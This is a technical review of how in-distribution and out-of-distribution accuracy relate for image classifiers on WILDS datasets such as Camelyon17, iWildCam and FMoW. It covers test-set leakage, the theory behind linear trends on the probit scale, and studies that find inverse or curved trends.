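*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) provides more direct evidence. It froze the features of a DenseNet-121 trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary retraining gave nearly the same accuracy every time, but a method designed to find different solutions produced classifiers whose accuracies varied more than those of ten complete networks trained with different seeds. One set of features can therefore support many tumour classifiers that behave differently on new tissue.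 An ID test cannot distinguish these classifiers if they all do well on images from the training hospitals.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point about a subset of Camelyon17 from two hospitals, where colour again correlates with cancer. Developers could easily overlook a network's reliance on colour, because their test images would normally come from the same hospitals as the training images.

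### Ten slides and 85,054 patches

The 85,054 patches in the OOD test set come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide show the same piece of lymph node, and one hospital stained and imaged all ten slides. So if a network misclassifies one patch, it is likely to misclassify many others for the same reason.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If each slide contributes *m* patches and *r* is the correlation between a model's errors on two patches from the same slide, *n* patches carry as much information as

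*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*)

independent ones. On Camelyon17, *m* is about 8,500. Even a small correlation of 0.05, chosen here only as an illustration, would reduce the 85,054 patches to the equivalent of about 200. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.8 points instead of 0.14.

The points can still fall on a line despite this uncertainty. If one slide is difficult for every model, all the points move down together and still form a line. They scatter only if models differ in which slides they get wrong, or if some models fail on images from the whole hospital and others do not.

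Miller and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They kept only the airplane and cat classes, so that the task had two classes like Camelyon17. For each test set, they picked *k* images per class and made randomly altered copies until they had 10,000 images. With *k* = 1, the test set contains only versions of one airplane and one cat, so a model that mistakes that cat for an airplane can lose almost half its score.

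The models scattered widely around the line with one or two source images per class, but followed it much more closely with 100 or 500. Miller and colleagues give R² values of 0.66 for the poor fit and 0.94 for the good fit.

They then did the same to the training set, building 50,000 training images from a few source images and leaving the test sets unchanged. R² was still 0.89 with only two source images per class. The repetitive training data made the models worse but didn't move them far from the line, so the scatter in this simulation came mainly from having too few distinct test images.

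The simulation shows that a repetitive test set can produce such scatter, but not how much scatter repetition causes on Camelyon17. A slide contains thousands of different patches of tissue, so ten slides are much more varied than altered copies of ten photographs, and nobody knows which *k* would correspond to them.

The colour-jitter result also shows that having few slides isn't enough to prevent a stable line. Miller and colleagues tested the jitter-trained models on the same ten slides, and R² still reached 0.95 after averaging. The small number of slides and their colours probably act together. All ten slides have the colours of one hospital, so a model that handles those colours badly gets thousands of patches wrong at once, while one that ignores colour is unaffected.

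Hong's results are consistent with this. The plain network averaged 36.1% accuracy on its worst group of test patches (WILDS groups them by slide). That is worse than coin flipping, so the network must have been systematically wrong about something those patches had in common. With Hong's augmentation, accuracy on the worst group rose to 84.9%.

Adding more patches from the same ten slides would not help, because the test set already has far more than are needed to rank models on those slides. *Predicting is not Understanding* reports that accuracy on 1% of the OOD test patches (fewer than 1,000) had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the full OOD test set. The test set lacks variety in slides and hospitals.

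### Overlap between training and ID test slides

The ID test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so a network can gain ID accuracy by learning features specific to those slides, which don't help at another hospital. For this reason, *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for tissue images, treats its own ID results on Camelyon17 as an upper bound.

The overlap could weaken the trend by pushing most models towards the top of the ID scale, where real differences between them are hard to see. Miller and colleagues do not report a test of this on Camelyon17, though it would be easy to do by holding out a few whole slides from each training hospital. They did find that a similar overlap had a large effect on iWildCam, as the next section discusses.

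### Other hospitals

The test hospital's patches look unusually distinctive, which might make it an especially difficult case, but the instability isn't limited to that hospital. *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network* (2023) describes training on one Camelyon17 hospital and testing on the other four. Without stain augmentation, scores varied greatly with the choice of hospitals, and augmentation narrowed the gaps.

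*PRISM* tests transfer between all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals. This is the right design for finding out whether each pair has its own line, but the paper covers only eight large pretrained models, which are too few and too similar to establish a baseline.

Images from different hospitals may differ in more than colour. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models pretrained on tissue images and found that the features of all ten strongly reflected which hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on these features confused two types of cancer, it was often because the images came from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues, in which accuracy still dropped between hospitals after stain normalisation was combined with a statistical correction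 of the features. These results concern different tasks and pretrained models, so they don't show what affects the accuracy of networks trained from scratch on Camelyon17, but they are a reason to doubt that standardising the colours would remove every difference between hospitals.

A search found no 2025 or 2026 repeat of the many-model plot on Camelyon17, so the 2021 plots are still the main evidence on the missing line. A better experiment would train a varied set of networks with and without colour jitter, use each hospital in turn as the test hospital, and measure ID accuracy on slides the networks had never seen. If a line appeared without jitter once the ID slides were new, the cause would be the overlap between the training and ID test slides. If a line appeared only when several hospitals were pooled into one test set, the cause would be that the current test set is too narrow.

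## Why does the result on iWildCam depend on how the photos are split?

Camera traps take photos in bursts. In the first version of iWildCam, frames from one burst could land in both the training set and the ID test set. A model could raise its ID score by recognising photos almost identical to ones it had trained on, which doesn't help at a new camera. ID scores were much less predictive of OOD scores on that version than on the current one, which divides the photos by date.

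Splitting the photos by date did not remove all the scatter. Many species have too few test photos for a reliable score, and many cameras record only a few species.

### Two versions of the dataset

In both versions of iWildCam, the OOD test uses cameras that contributed no training photos. According to Miller and colleagues, version 1.0 randomly assigned each photo from the training cameras to either the training set or the ID test set. Version 2.0 randomly assigns whole dates instead, so photos from the same burst stay together.

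The table gives the scores of the default network, which Koh and colleagues trained on both versions. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over training runs.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 217,609 | 203,029 |
| Cameras | 324 | 323 |
| Classes | 186 | 182 |
| ID macro F1 | 82.5 (1.3) | 47.0 (1.4) |
| OOD macro F1 | 27.8 (1.3) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| ID accuracy | 96.5 (0.2) | 75.7 (0.3) |
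| OOD accuracy | 62.9 (0.5) | 71.6 (2.5) |

The gap between ID and OOD macro F1 shrank from about 55 points to 16, almost entirely because the ID score fell. An inflated ID score therefore probably explains most of the apparent drop in performance on new cameras in version 1.0. The comparison isn't exact, because Koh and colleagues also removed the "unknown" class, indoor photos and photos with people in the background, and the OOD test cameras differ slightly.

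Published accounts also disagree about how version 1.0 was split. Koh and colleagues wrote in December 2020 that its ID test photos were taken on different dates from the training photos. Miller and colleagues, three of whom also worked on WILDS, later described a random split. The later account fits the scores better, because the 35-point fall in ID macro F1 would be hard to explain if both versions were split by date.

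### How leakage hides the trend

*Leakage* means that information about the test examples has reached the training set. Miller and colleagues repeated their iWildCam experiment on version 1.0, using a range of architectures and learning rates, without weight decay. The correlation between ID and OOD scores was far weaker. The fine-tuned models formed a nearly vertical band because their ID scores were high and close together, while their OOD scores varied widely.

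A simple calculation shows how leakage on the ID side alone can do this. Suppose a share *s* of the ID test photos have a near-copy in the training set. Let *c* be a model's accuracy on those photos and *a* its accuracy on photos without a near-copy. Then

ID accuracy = *s* · *c* + (1 − *s*) · *a*.

The table uses *s* = 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration, and three invented models.

| Model | Accuracy on near-copies (*c*) | Accuracy on other photos (*a*) | ID accuracy |
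|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 50% | 94.1% |
| B | 99% | 70% | 96.1% |
| C | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |

Model B is 20 points better than A on photos without a near-copy, but only 2 points better on the ID test. The probit scale restores some of this difference by stretching high accuracies, but the distance between A and B is still only 0.20, compared with 0.52 if there were no near-copies. Photos from new cameras have no near-copies, so the full difference can still appear in the OOD scores. The models' points are therefore close together along the horizontal ID axis but spread out along the vertical OOD axis.

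If every model had the same *c*, leakage would only make the line steeper. But models differ in how well they remember their training photos, and small differences can reorder them on the ID test. Model C is as good as B on photos without a near-copy, yet it has the lowest ID score of the three because it remembers its training photos slightly less well.

Koh and colleagues saw something similar on version 1.0 when they trained with DeepCORAL, a method that pushes a network to compute similar features for photos from different cameras. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 8.8 points for ID macro F1 but only 1.4 for OOD macro F1. This was partly because they stopped one run early, as its score on new cameras levelled off sooner than its score on familiar ones. More training would mostly have raised that run's ID score. This is consistent with late training mainly improving memory, though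 three runs are weak evidence.

A near-vertical band is useless as a baseline for effective robustness. Models with almost the same ID score get almost the same predicted OOD score, so any model that is simply a better classifier would look robust.

Miller and colleagues point out that their two experiments also differed in ways other than the split. On version 1.0 they used smaller images (224 by 224 pixels instead of 448 by 448), slightly different learning rates and training lengths, and no filter for doubtful labels. They are still confident that the split was the main cause. This seems right, because smaller images contain less detail and should, if anything, lower ID scores, and the filter made little difference on version 2.0.

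A direct test would hold back a few frames from the training bursts and use them as a second, leaky ID test set. Each model would then have two ID scores and one OOD score, and the plots of OOD score against each ID score would differ only in leakage. A search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026.

### What still blurs the line in version 2.0

The trend on version 2.0 is clearer but still loose, especially for models trained from scratch. Some test photos are still near-copies of training photos. The dates were assigned at random, so a test day can fall between two training days, and an empty clearing at noon looks much the same on all three. Miller and colleagues mention such empty frames as a possible source of scatter that they did not investigate.

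The direct effect on macro F1 must be small, because "empty" is only one of many classes. If 100 classes appear in the test, raising the F1 score for "empty" from 0.8 to 1 raises macro F1 by only 0.002. The effect on plain accuracy could be much larger, since about a third of the photos are empty. This matters for the fit by Baek and colleagues, who used plain accuracy.

Rare species are a bigger problem for macro F1. A species with four test photos gets an F1 score of 1 if a model identifies all four and gives no other photo that species' name. If the model also gives the name to four of the thousands of other photos, the score drops to 0.67.

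Miller and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each model's macro F1 in two steps. For a class with *n* test photos, they took the half-width δ of a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, assuming *n*/2 successes in *n* trials, which is close to the widest case. With 10 photos, δ is 0.31, so a measured F1 score of 0.60 could mean anything from 0.29 to 0.91. With 100 photos it is 0.10. They then averaged over the *C* classes in the test:

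macro F1 ± (average δ) / √*C*

With 100 classes and an average δ of 0.3, macro F1 would be uncertain by 3 points either way. They avoided the bootstrap, a common alternative that draws new test sets at random from the existing one, because some draws would contain no photos of a rare species.

Miller and colleagues consider these intervals somewhat too wide. But the intervals could be too narrow for rare species, because the formula treats photos as independent, and ten photos of a rare animal may all come from one or two bursts.

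The ID and OOD tests also don't cover the same species. Koh and colleagues average scores only over the classes present in each test set, and a rare species may appear in only one of them. If a model is unusually good at recognising a species found only in the ID test, its point on the plot moves right but not up.

Wrong labels add less scatter, since R² barely rose when Miller and colleagues dropped frames with doubtful labels from the test. They kept a frame only if its label was "empty" or if MegaDetector, a separately trained program that finds animals in camera-trap photos, detected one with at least 95% confidence.

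The small gain makes sense if the errors are about equally common at familiar and new cameras, as Koh and colleagues believe. Such errors lower both scores for every model, but they don't necessarily move a model off the line. However, the filter left the training labels unchanged, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of training on wrong labels.

### Species tied to particular cameras

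In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) counted the classes each iWildCam camera had recorded. The counts ranged from 1 to 24, out of 182 classes in total. Half of the cameras had fewer than five, and only about a quarter had more than ten.

A network that recognises a camera's background can therefore rule out most species without using the animal's appearance. This works on the ID test, because the cameras are familiar, but fails on the OOD test, which uses new cameras. Splitting the photos by date doesn't stop the network from relying on the background, because the same cameras can appear in both training and test. Learning which animals live near each camera isn't leakage in the usual sense, since it helps anyone who keeps using the same cameras.

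Koh and colleagues suspect that networks overfit to particular species at particular cameras. If networks differ in how much they do this, as networks on Camelyon17 differ in how much they rely on colour, then networks with equal ID scores would have different OOD scores. This could explain some of the scatter on iWildCam, but neither Miller and colleagues nor Irie and colleagues tested it.

### Validation scores and the choice of metric

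WILDS provides an OOD validation set from 32 further cameras so that researchers can choose settings without using the OOD test set. Irie and colleagues found it unreliable for this. They trained the default network three times and picked checkpoints from the same runs, once by validation accuracy and once by validation macro F1. On the validation cameras, the checkpoints picked by accuracy averaged 66.6% accuracy and those picked by macro F1 averaged 64.1%. On the test cameras the order reversed, with 68.6% for those picked by accuracy and 69.0% for those picked by macro F1.

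Irie and colleagues' explanation is that the validation and test photos also come from different cameras from each other. The default network's scores fit this, since its macro F1 is higher on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (37.4 against 31.0) but its accuracy is lower (62.7% against 71.6%). Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to different mixes of species and empty frames.

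Comparing two ways of picking checkpoints from three runs gives little evidence that the correlation is weak in general. A wide range of models might still rank in roughly the same order on both sets of cameras. But a lead of two or three points on the validation cameras clearly doesn't justify expecting a lead on the test cameras.

Irie and colleagues also recommend choosing a separate checkpoint for each metric. Checkpoints chosen by validation macro F1 reached a macro F1 of 38.3, compared with 36.6 for those chosen by accuracy. A plot that mixed models chosen in different ways would therefore have extra scatter. Miller and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of architectures by using the final epoch of every model.

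Irie and colleagues checked the validation scores every 1,000 training steps instead of once per epoch, so they chose among nearly 100 checkpoints instead of 12. This raised the validation scores by about two points, but some of the gain is probably luck, because the highest of 100 noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of 12.

Better settings also improved the test scores on FMoW. With a smaller batch size, a higher learning rate and more frequent checks, Irie and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 62.3% ID and 55.6% OOD. The FMoW line of Baek and colleagues predicts 55.4% OOD for that ID accuracy, so the tuning moved the network along the line without making it more robust.

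### How to build an ID test set

Near-duplicate photos have to stay on the same side of the split. For camera traps, each burst should at least stay together, as in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), which has bursts of 3 to more than 10 frames. If the files don't record which frames belong together, timestamps can be used to group them. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a collection of night-time photos from Japan, groups frames from one site that are no more than 120 seconds apart, because a camera typically fires again after 5 to 60 seconds.

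A burst can still be too small a unit to split by, because the same animal may come back ten minutes later. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) kept all images of a class from one device and one day together, because a single insect often set off several recordings.

Splitting by larger units, such as dates, can put all the photos of a rare species on one side of the split, because the species may have appeared on only one day. Koh and colleagues had to remove test photos of classes that were missing from the training set. They also moved all photos from cameras with too few dates into the training set, since the ID test set is meant to cover only cameras that the model has seen.

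File names and times can be wrong, so the images themselves should also be checked after grouping. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife, compared each validation and test image with its closest matches in the training set, using a compact fingerprint of the image and the features of a neural network. It found no near-copies by its thresholds, but between 16% and 18% of the images shared a camera view with a training image while showing different content. Some shared backgrounds are unavoidable in an ID test on familiar cameras, so it helps to report scores separately for cameras with few species and cameras with many.

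For rare species, the number of separate visits is a better guide to a score's reliability than the number of photos. *SatoyamaCT* counts photos no more than 30 minutes apart as one event. By that count, a species with ten test photos might have only one event, and its F1 score would then depend on one visit by one animal.

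## What makes a line appear, break or reverse?

A line appears when a shift weakens every model's signal by about the same factor. It breaks when the size of this effect depends on which features a model uses. It can reverse, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, if the features that help on ID data lead to wrong predictions on OOD data.

Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simplified mathematical setting. Other researchers later found inverse trends on real data, including Camelyon17. On FMoW, an inverse trend appeared only after researchers altered the training data.

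### Two clouds of points

The simplified task has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, its features. Class +1 forms a round cloud of points around a mean μ and class −1 forms one around −μ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every feature. The shift changes the mean and the noise:

μ′ = α · μ + β · Δ  and  σ′ = γ · σ

The clouds move closer together if α is below 1 and become wider if γ is above 1. Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and β sets how far the mean moves in that direction.

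The models are linear classifiers. Each one multiplies the features by weights, adds up the results and answers +1 if the sum is positive. Let **w** be the weights, rescaled to length 1. For class +1, the sum has mean **w**·μ and standard deviation σ, so it is positive with probability Φ(**w**·μ/σ). By symmetry, the accuracy on class −1 is the same. Hence

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = **w**·μ / σ.

In this setting the probit of a model's accuracy is its signal-to-noise ratio, which is one reason to expect straighter trends on the probit scale. Replacing μ and σ by their shifted values gives

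Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · **w**·Δ.

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term is a classifier's distance from the line, which depends on how closely the random direction Δ aligns with the classifier's weights.

In high dimensions this distance is small. The squares of the *d* components of Δ add up to 1, so a typical component has a size of about 1/√*d*. All directions are equally likely, so the same holds for the component along **w**, as long as **w** does not depend on Δ. Any classifier trained only on ID data meets this condition. A standard bound says that the component exceeds *z* in size with probability at most 2·exp(−*dz*²/2). Setting this probability to δ and solving for *z* gives Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

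|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / *d*).

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.7, as in the worked example near the start, so a classifier with 95% ID accuracy should get 87.5% OOD. If β = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the deviation to about 0.004 on the probit scale with 100,000 features, which puts OOD accuracy between 87.4% and 87.6%. With 100 features, the limit is 0.14, and OOD accuracy could be from 84.5% to 90.1%.

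These bounds are for one classifier. Covering 1,000 classifiers at once raises the allowed deviation with 100,000 features only to 0.007, so the whole scatter plot would look like a line.

Miller and colleagues simulated this setting with 100,000 features and the same α, β and γ. They trained two kinds of linear classifier, varying the amount of data, the number of features and the strength of regularisation, and the results matched the theorem. Nearest neighbours and random forests also followed the line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

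The theorem could also explain why more data, longer training and different settings all moved models along the line in the FMoW checks. These changes alter **w** and so raise or lower the signal-to-noise ratio, but the shift still multiplies that ratio by the same α/γ.

### When the shift and the model are not independent

The proof fails if Δ depends on the classifier. Suppose an adversary picks Δ to point against the weights, so that **w**·Δ = −1. In the example above, the classifier with 95% ID accuracy then gets only 74% OOD. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, a much weaker attack also broke the linear trend, most of all for the classifier it targeted. The shift had a component of −0.03 along that classifier's weights, about ten times the typical size of a random component with 100,000 features.

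Networks trained on the same images often learn similar features, and a natural shift, such as a change in a hospital's staining, may happen to affect those features even though nobody designed it to fool a particular network. The line breaks because the shift's component along the classifier's weights differs from one classifier to another. If the component were the same for every classifier, the line would only move up or down.

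Pretraining can make **w** depend on Δ in a way that raises OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a third source whose class mean was close to the shifted one. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers trained with each amount of extra data seemed to form a separate line. In the worked example, a component of +0.1 would raise OOD accuracy from 87.5% to 88.5%, an effective robustness of one percentage point. Real pretraining has this effect on some shifts but not others.

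### Noise with a different shape

The theorem also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. In most real data, some combinations of features vary a lot and others hardly at all. The *covariance* of the data describes this pattern.

Suppose the noise has variance *v* along a classifier's weights, and the shift adds the same amount of noise, with variance *s*², in every direction. Then

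Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = √(*v* / (*v* + *s*²)) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

The factor now depends on the classifier. For example, when *s*² = 0.2, two classifiers with 95% ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracies. One that relies on a high-variance direction with *v* = 1 gets 93.3% OOD, while one that relies on a low-variance direction with *v* = 0.04 gets 74.9%, because the added noise has five times the variance of the original noise. If the added noise instead had the same covariance as the original noise, *s*² would be proportional to *v*, so the factor would be the same for every classifier and their accuracies would again fall on a line.

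Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by evaluating the same models on images with two kinds of added noise of similar strength. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equal in all directions and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

This experiment is the best evidence for the theory, because the theory predicted which kind of noise would give a better line. But it used only one dataset and artificial noise. The networks are not linear, and the experiment matched the covariance of the images, whereas the theory is about the features a classifier uses. Miller and colleagues also found that image corruptions gave straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but did not explain why.

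### What the Gaussian model leaves out

In the Gaussian model, a classifier that performs at chance on in-distribution (ID) data also performs at chance on new data, so the line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%. The FMoW line doesn't pass through that point. In the fit by Baek and colleagues, a model with 50% ID accuracy gets about 43.5% on the later images. This is unsurprising because FMoW has 62 classes of unequal size and the Gaussian model has two equal ones, but it means the theorem can't reproduce the basic shape of the FMoW line without changes.

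We also can't use the theorem to predict whether a dataset will have a line. Nobody knows what α, β, γ and Δ would be for a change of camera or a later satellite image, and there is no obvious way to measure them without first testing many models. Miller and colleagues present the theorem's model only as a starting point for theory. It does provide a list of things to look for when a line fails. The most important is a shift that affects features the tested models have learned to use.

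### How a shortcut reverses the trend

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which may use the grass as a shortcut and classify any animal on it as a cow.

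A two-feature version of the Gaussian model, with invented numbers, illustrates what a shortcut can do. Both features have noise with a standard deviation of 1. For class +1, the core feature has a mean of 1 in both the familiar and the new data. The shortcut also has a mean of 1 in the familiar data, but its mean is −0.5 in the new data, so it points weakly to the wrong class there.

| Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
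|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 91.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 63.8% |

Training for ID accuracy favours equal weights, which give the lowest OOD accuracy of the three. Between the last two rows, a gain of 1.1 points in ID accuracy comes with a drop of about 11 points in OOD accuracy.

But the same harmful shortcut can also produce a rising line. Suppose every classifier gives equal weight to the two features, and they differ only in how much weight they put on irrelevant ones. Each classifier's irrelevant weight divides both of its probits by the same number, so all the classifiers lie on a line with slope 0.25. The best classifier on familiar data is then also the best on new data, even though the shortcut hurts all of them. The direction of a trend therefore depends on how the models in the plot differ, as well as on the shift.

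### Inverse trends on Camelyon17 and other datasets

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that researchers had missed inverse trends because their models differed in the wrong ways. They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They froze each network's features and retrained only the final linear layer for one to ten epochs, using ten new seeds per network, which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

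To get more variety, they then repeated the retraining with 24 classifiers at a time and a penalty for similarity:

loss = classification loss + 10 · similarity of the classifiers' gradients

A classifier's gradient shows which features its prediction is most sensitive to. The penalty is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so training pushes them to use different ones. Training with this penalty produced another 24,000 models.

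When Teney and colleagues plotted the models from each original network separately, OOD accuracy among the ordinary models tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, which happened mainly as the number of epochs increased. The range of ID accuracies was very narrow, and the trend was sometimes visible only on enlarged plots. The trend was much clearer with the more varied models. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

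Teney and colleagues could also make the inverse trend disappear. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten original networks in one plot, the points formed a vertical band. Differences between the original networks were large enough to hide the trend within each one. Wenzel and colleagues had seen such a band in an earlier large study, in which they fine-tuned many ImageNet models, and had reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues suggest that varying the architecture, as that study did, adds less variety than one might expect, because different architectures often learn similar features.

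On five other datasets they trained models with ordinary methods, without the similarity penalty, and plotted every epoch of every run.

| Dataset | Task | Trend found |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | subject of a research paper, later years | clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | type of bird, with backgrounds swapped | clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic comment | trade-off after fine-tuning, hardly any with frozen features |
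| WildTime-Yearbook | male or female portrait, other years | mostly rising, slight trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | return to hospital, other years | mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, but one of the four is slight. Waterbirds is also an artificial dataset, built so that the link between bird and background reverses in the test data.

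The Camelyon17 result has limits too. The similarity penalty is designed to find unusual classifiers, so the plots show that models with high OOD and lower ID accuracy exist, but not that normal training would produce them. Only the last layer varies within each plot. Because the ID and training patches come from the same slides, the fall in OOD accuracy over extra epochs could be ordinary overfitting that the ID test doesn't detect.

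The trade-off on this dataset is avoidable. Teney and colleagues note that methods using more knowledge about the task exceed both their best ID and their best OOD accuracy. Colour augmentation is one way to use such knowledge.

Teney and colleagues did not test FMoW or iWildCam, so none of this overturns the line on FMoW. In the original checks, FMoW models stayed on the line from epoch to epoch. A search for unusual classifiers on frozen FMoW features would be a harder test. Finding none above the line would be strong evidence that the line doesn't appear only because the models are similar.

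Teney and colleagues also prove that a trade-off can occur in linear regression. In their setting, it is enough for the shortcut to become much more or less noisy on new data, even if it still points to the right answer, because the model gives it the weight that suited the training data. They suggest that small shifts give rising lines and larger ones give vertical bands or inverse trends, as more features become unreliable. They call this ordering informal, and a large drop in accuracy is not enough to reverse a trend, since the default models lose about as much on FMoW (in the worst region) as on Camelyon17, but only FMoW has a line.

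### Memorising wrong labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse a line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, using an altered, 30-class version of FMoW whose training data contain an artificial link between region and label. They corrupted training labels at random with probability 0.5, then fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet models with different architectures, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. They computed the OOD score on the original WILDS test images.

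Among models that fitted every corrupted label, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Without corrupted labels, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. It also rose, but more weakly, among models that trained on corrupted labels without fitting all of them, for example because training stopped early. So neither the artificial link nor the corrupted labels reversed the trend alone. Sanyal and colleagues saw the same reversal on coloured handwritten digits once the share of corrupted labels was high enough.

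Their explanation is that useful features can't account for a wrong label, so to fit one, a network has to give weight to irrelevant features that happen to distinguish that example. These weights do little harm on data like the training data, but they make the network sensitive to any shift in those features.

A theorem for linear classifiers shows how fast the harm can grow. Suppose a classifier puts equal weight on *k* irrelevant features, and the shift moves each of them against its weight by *a* on average, with a random spread of *s*. For an example that the classifier only barely gets right, the chance of an error after the shift is at least

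1 − exp(−*k* · *a*² / (2*s*²)).

With *a* = 0.3 and *s* = 1, this is 36% for 10 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. The shift must point against the weights on average, as in the adversarial case of Miller and colleagues, because a shift in an unrelated direction would not have this effect.

More training data can lower OOD accuracy when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because the model has more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with 300 features, only one of which was useful, larger training sets with some wrong labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

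A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the link between region and label was artificial. The original FMoW probably has some wrong labels too, but its line is tight. The mechanism is more plausible on iWildCam, where some frames are labelled with an animal that had already left. A network can memorise such a frame only by its background, which does not help it classify images from a new camera.

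### Curved trends

Some trends bend before they reverse. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shifts in which the same groups appear in training and in use but in different proportions. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In training, 90% of the images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and in the OOD test each group made up half. The two scores are then

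ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the ID test set and half of the OOD test set. If one model is more accurate than another on the majority but less accurate on the minority, it has higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy when its deficit on the minority is between one and nine times its advantage on the majority. For example, a model with 95% accuracy on the majority and 30% on the minority has 88.5% ID and 62.5% OOD accuracy, while a model with 90% and 40% has 85% ID and 65% OOD accuracy.

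Liang and colleagues found that minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy followed a curve, which they call a "moon shape". The curve was the same across architectures and settings, and it also appeared in models trained from scratch. It was more pronounced on the three datasets with a spurious correlation, such as cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, than on the three where the minority was merely rare. Strengthening the spurious correlation in a controlled experiment made the curve bend more. On parts of some curves, minority accuracy fell steadily as majority accuracy rose.

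A straight line on the probit scale is curved in plain percentages, so a curve in percentages is not in itself a departure from accuracy on the line. But the probit preserves order, so a stretch that falls in percentages also falls on the probit scale. Liang and colleagues say that their results complement the earlier work on lines rather than contradict it. This seems right, because the scores remain closely related and only the shape of the relationship changes. This view also fits the flattening trend on CivilComments, where the concern is poor performance on comments about particular groups.

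The tight lines for worst-region accuracy suggest that FMoW doesn't show a similar curve, at least for groups as large as world regions, even though it combines a change of years with a change of regions.

### Inverse trends inside a rising one

Smaller groups could still behave differently. In the paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues searched for them with an algorithm called OODSelect. It records which images each model classifies correctly, then adjusts the selection of images until the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images is as low as possible. To guard against chance, they used separate groups of models to choose the images and to test the result.

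On Terra Incognita, a camera-trap dataset outside WILDS, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images from the new camera but −0.77 over a chosen subset of 1,000. The chosen images tended to show partly hidden animals or be taken in infrared, while the rest looked more like the training images, with animals centred in daylight. For some of the other datasets, the table gives the largest sets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

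| OOD test data | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |

These shares look more dramatic than they are, because a correlation of −0.3 corresponds to an R² of only 0.09. Many of the largest sets therefore have a weak inverse trend rather than an inverse line. The chest X-ray set has a stronger correlation, at −0.60. Neither Camelyon17 set has the 85,054 patches of the standard OOD test set, so Salaudeen and colleagues seem to have chosen different hospitals. They do not report results for FMoW or iWildCam.

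The inverse trend also held for separate test models, which is good evidence that the algorithm didn't find it by chance. Random sets of images kept the rising trend, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the algorithm was not just picking hard images. But the test models were evaluated on the same images, so the result doesn't show how to recognise such cases in advance.

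Wrong test labels could create the same pattern. Better models give the true answer more often, which counts as an error when the label is wrong. The check with the hardest images doesn't fully rule this out, because almost every model fails on those images, which leaves little variation to correlate. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the pattern in a set as large as three quarters of the data, but they could matter in the small sets.

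The subsets count against one explanation of the line. As Teney and colleagues summarise it, Mania and Sra attribute lines partly to models rarely getting an image right when a more accurate model gets it wrong. If a less accurate model never did this, the more accurate model would do at least as well on every subset, and OODSelect would find no such subsets. On these datasets, less accurate models must do this fairly often, even where the overall trend rises.

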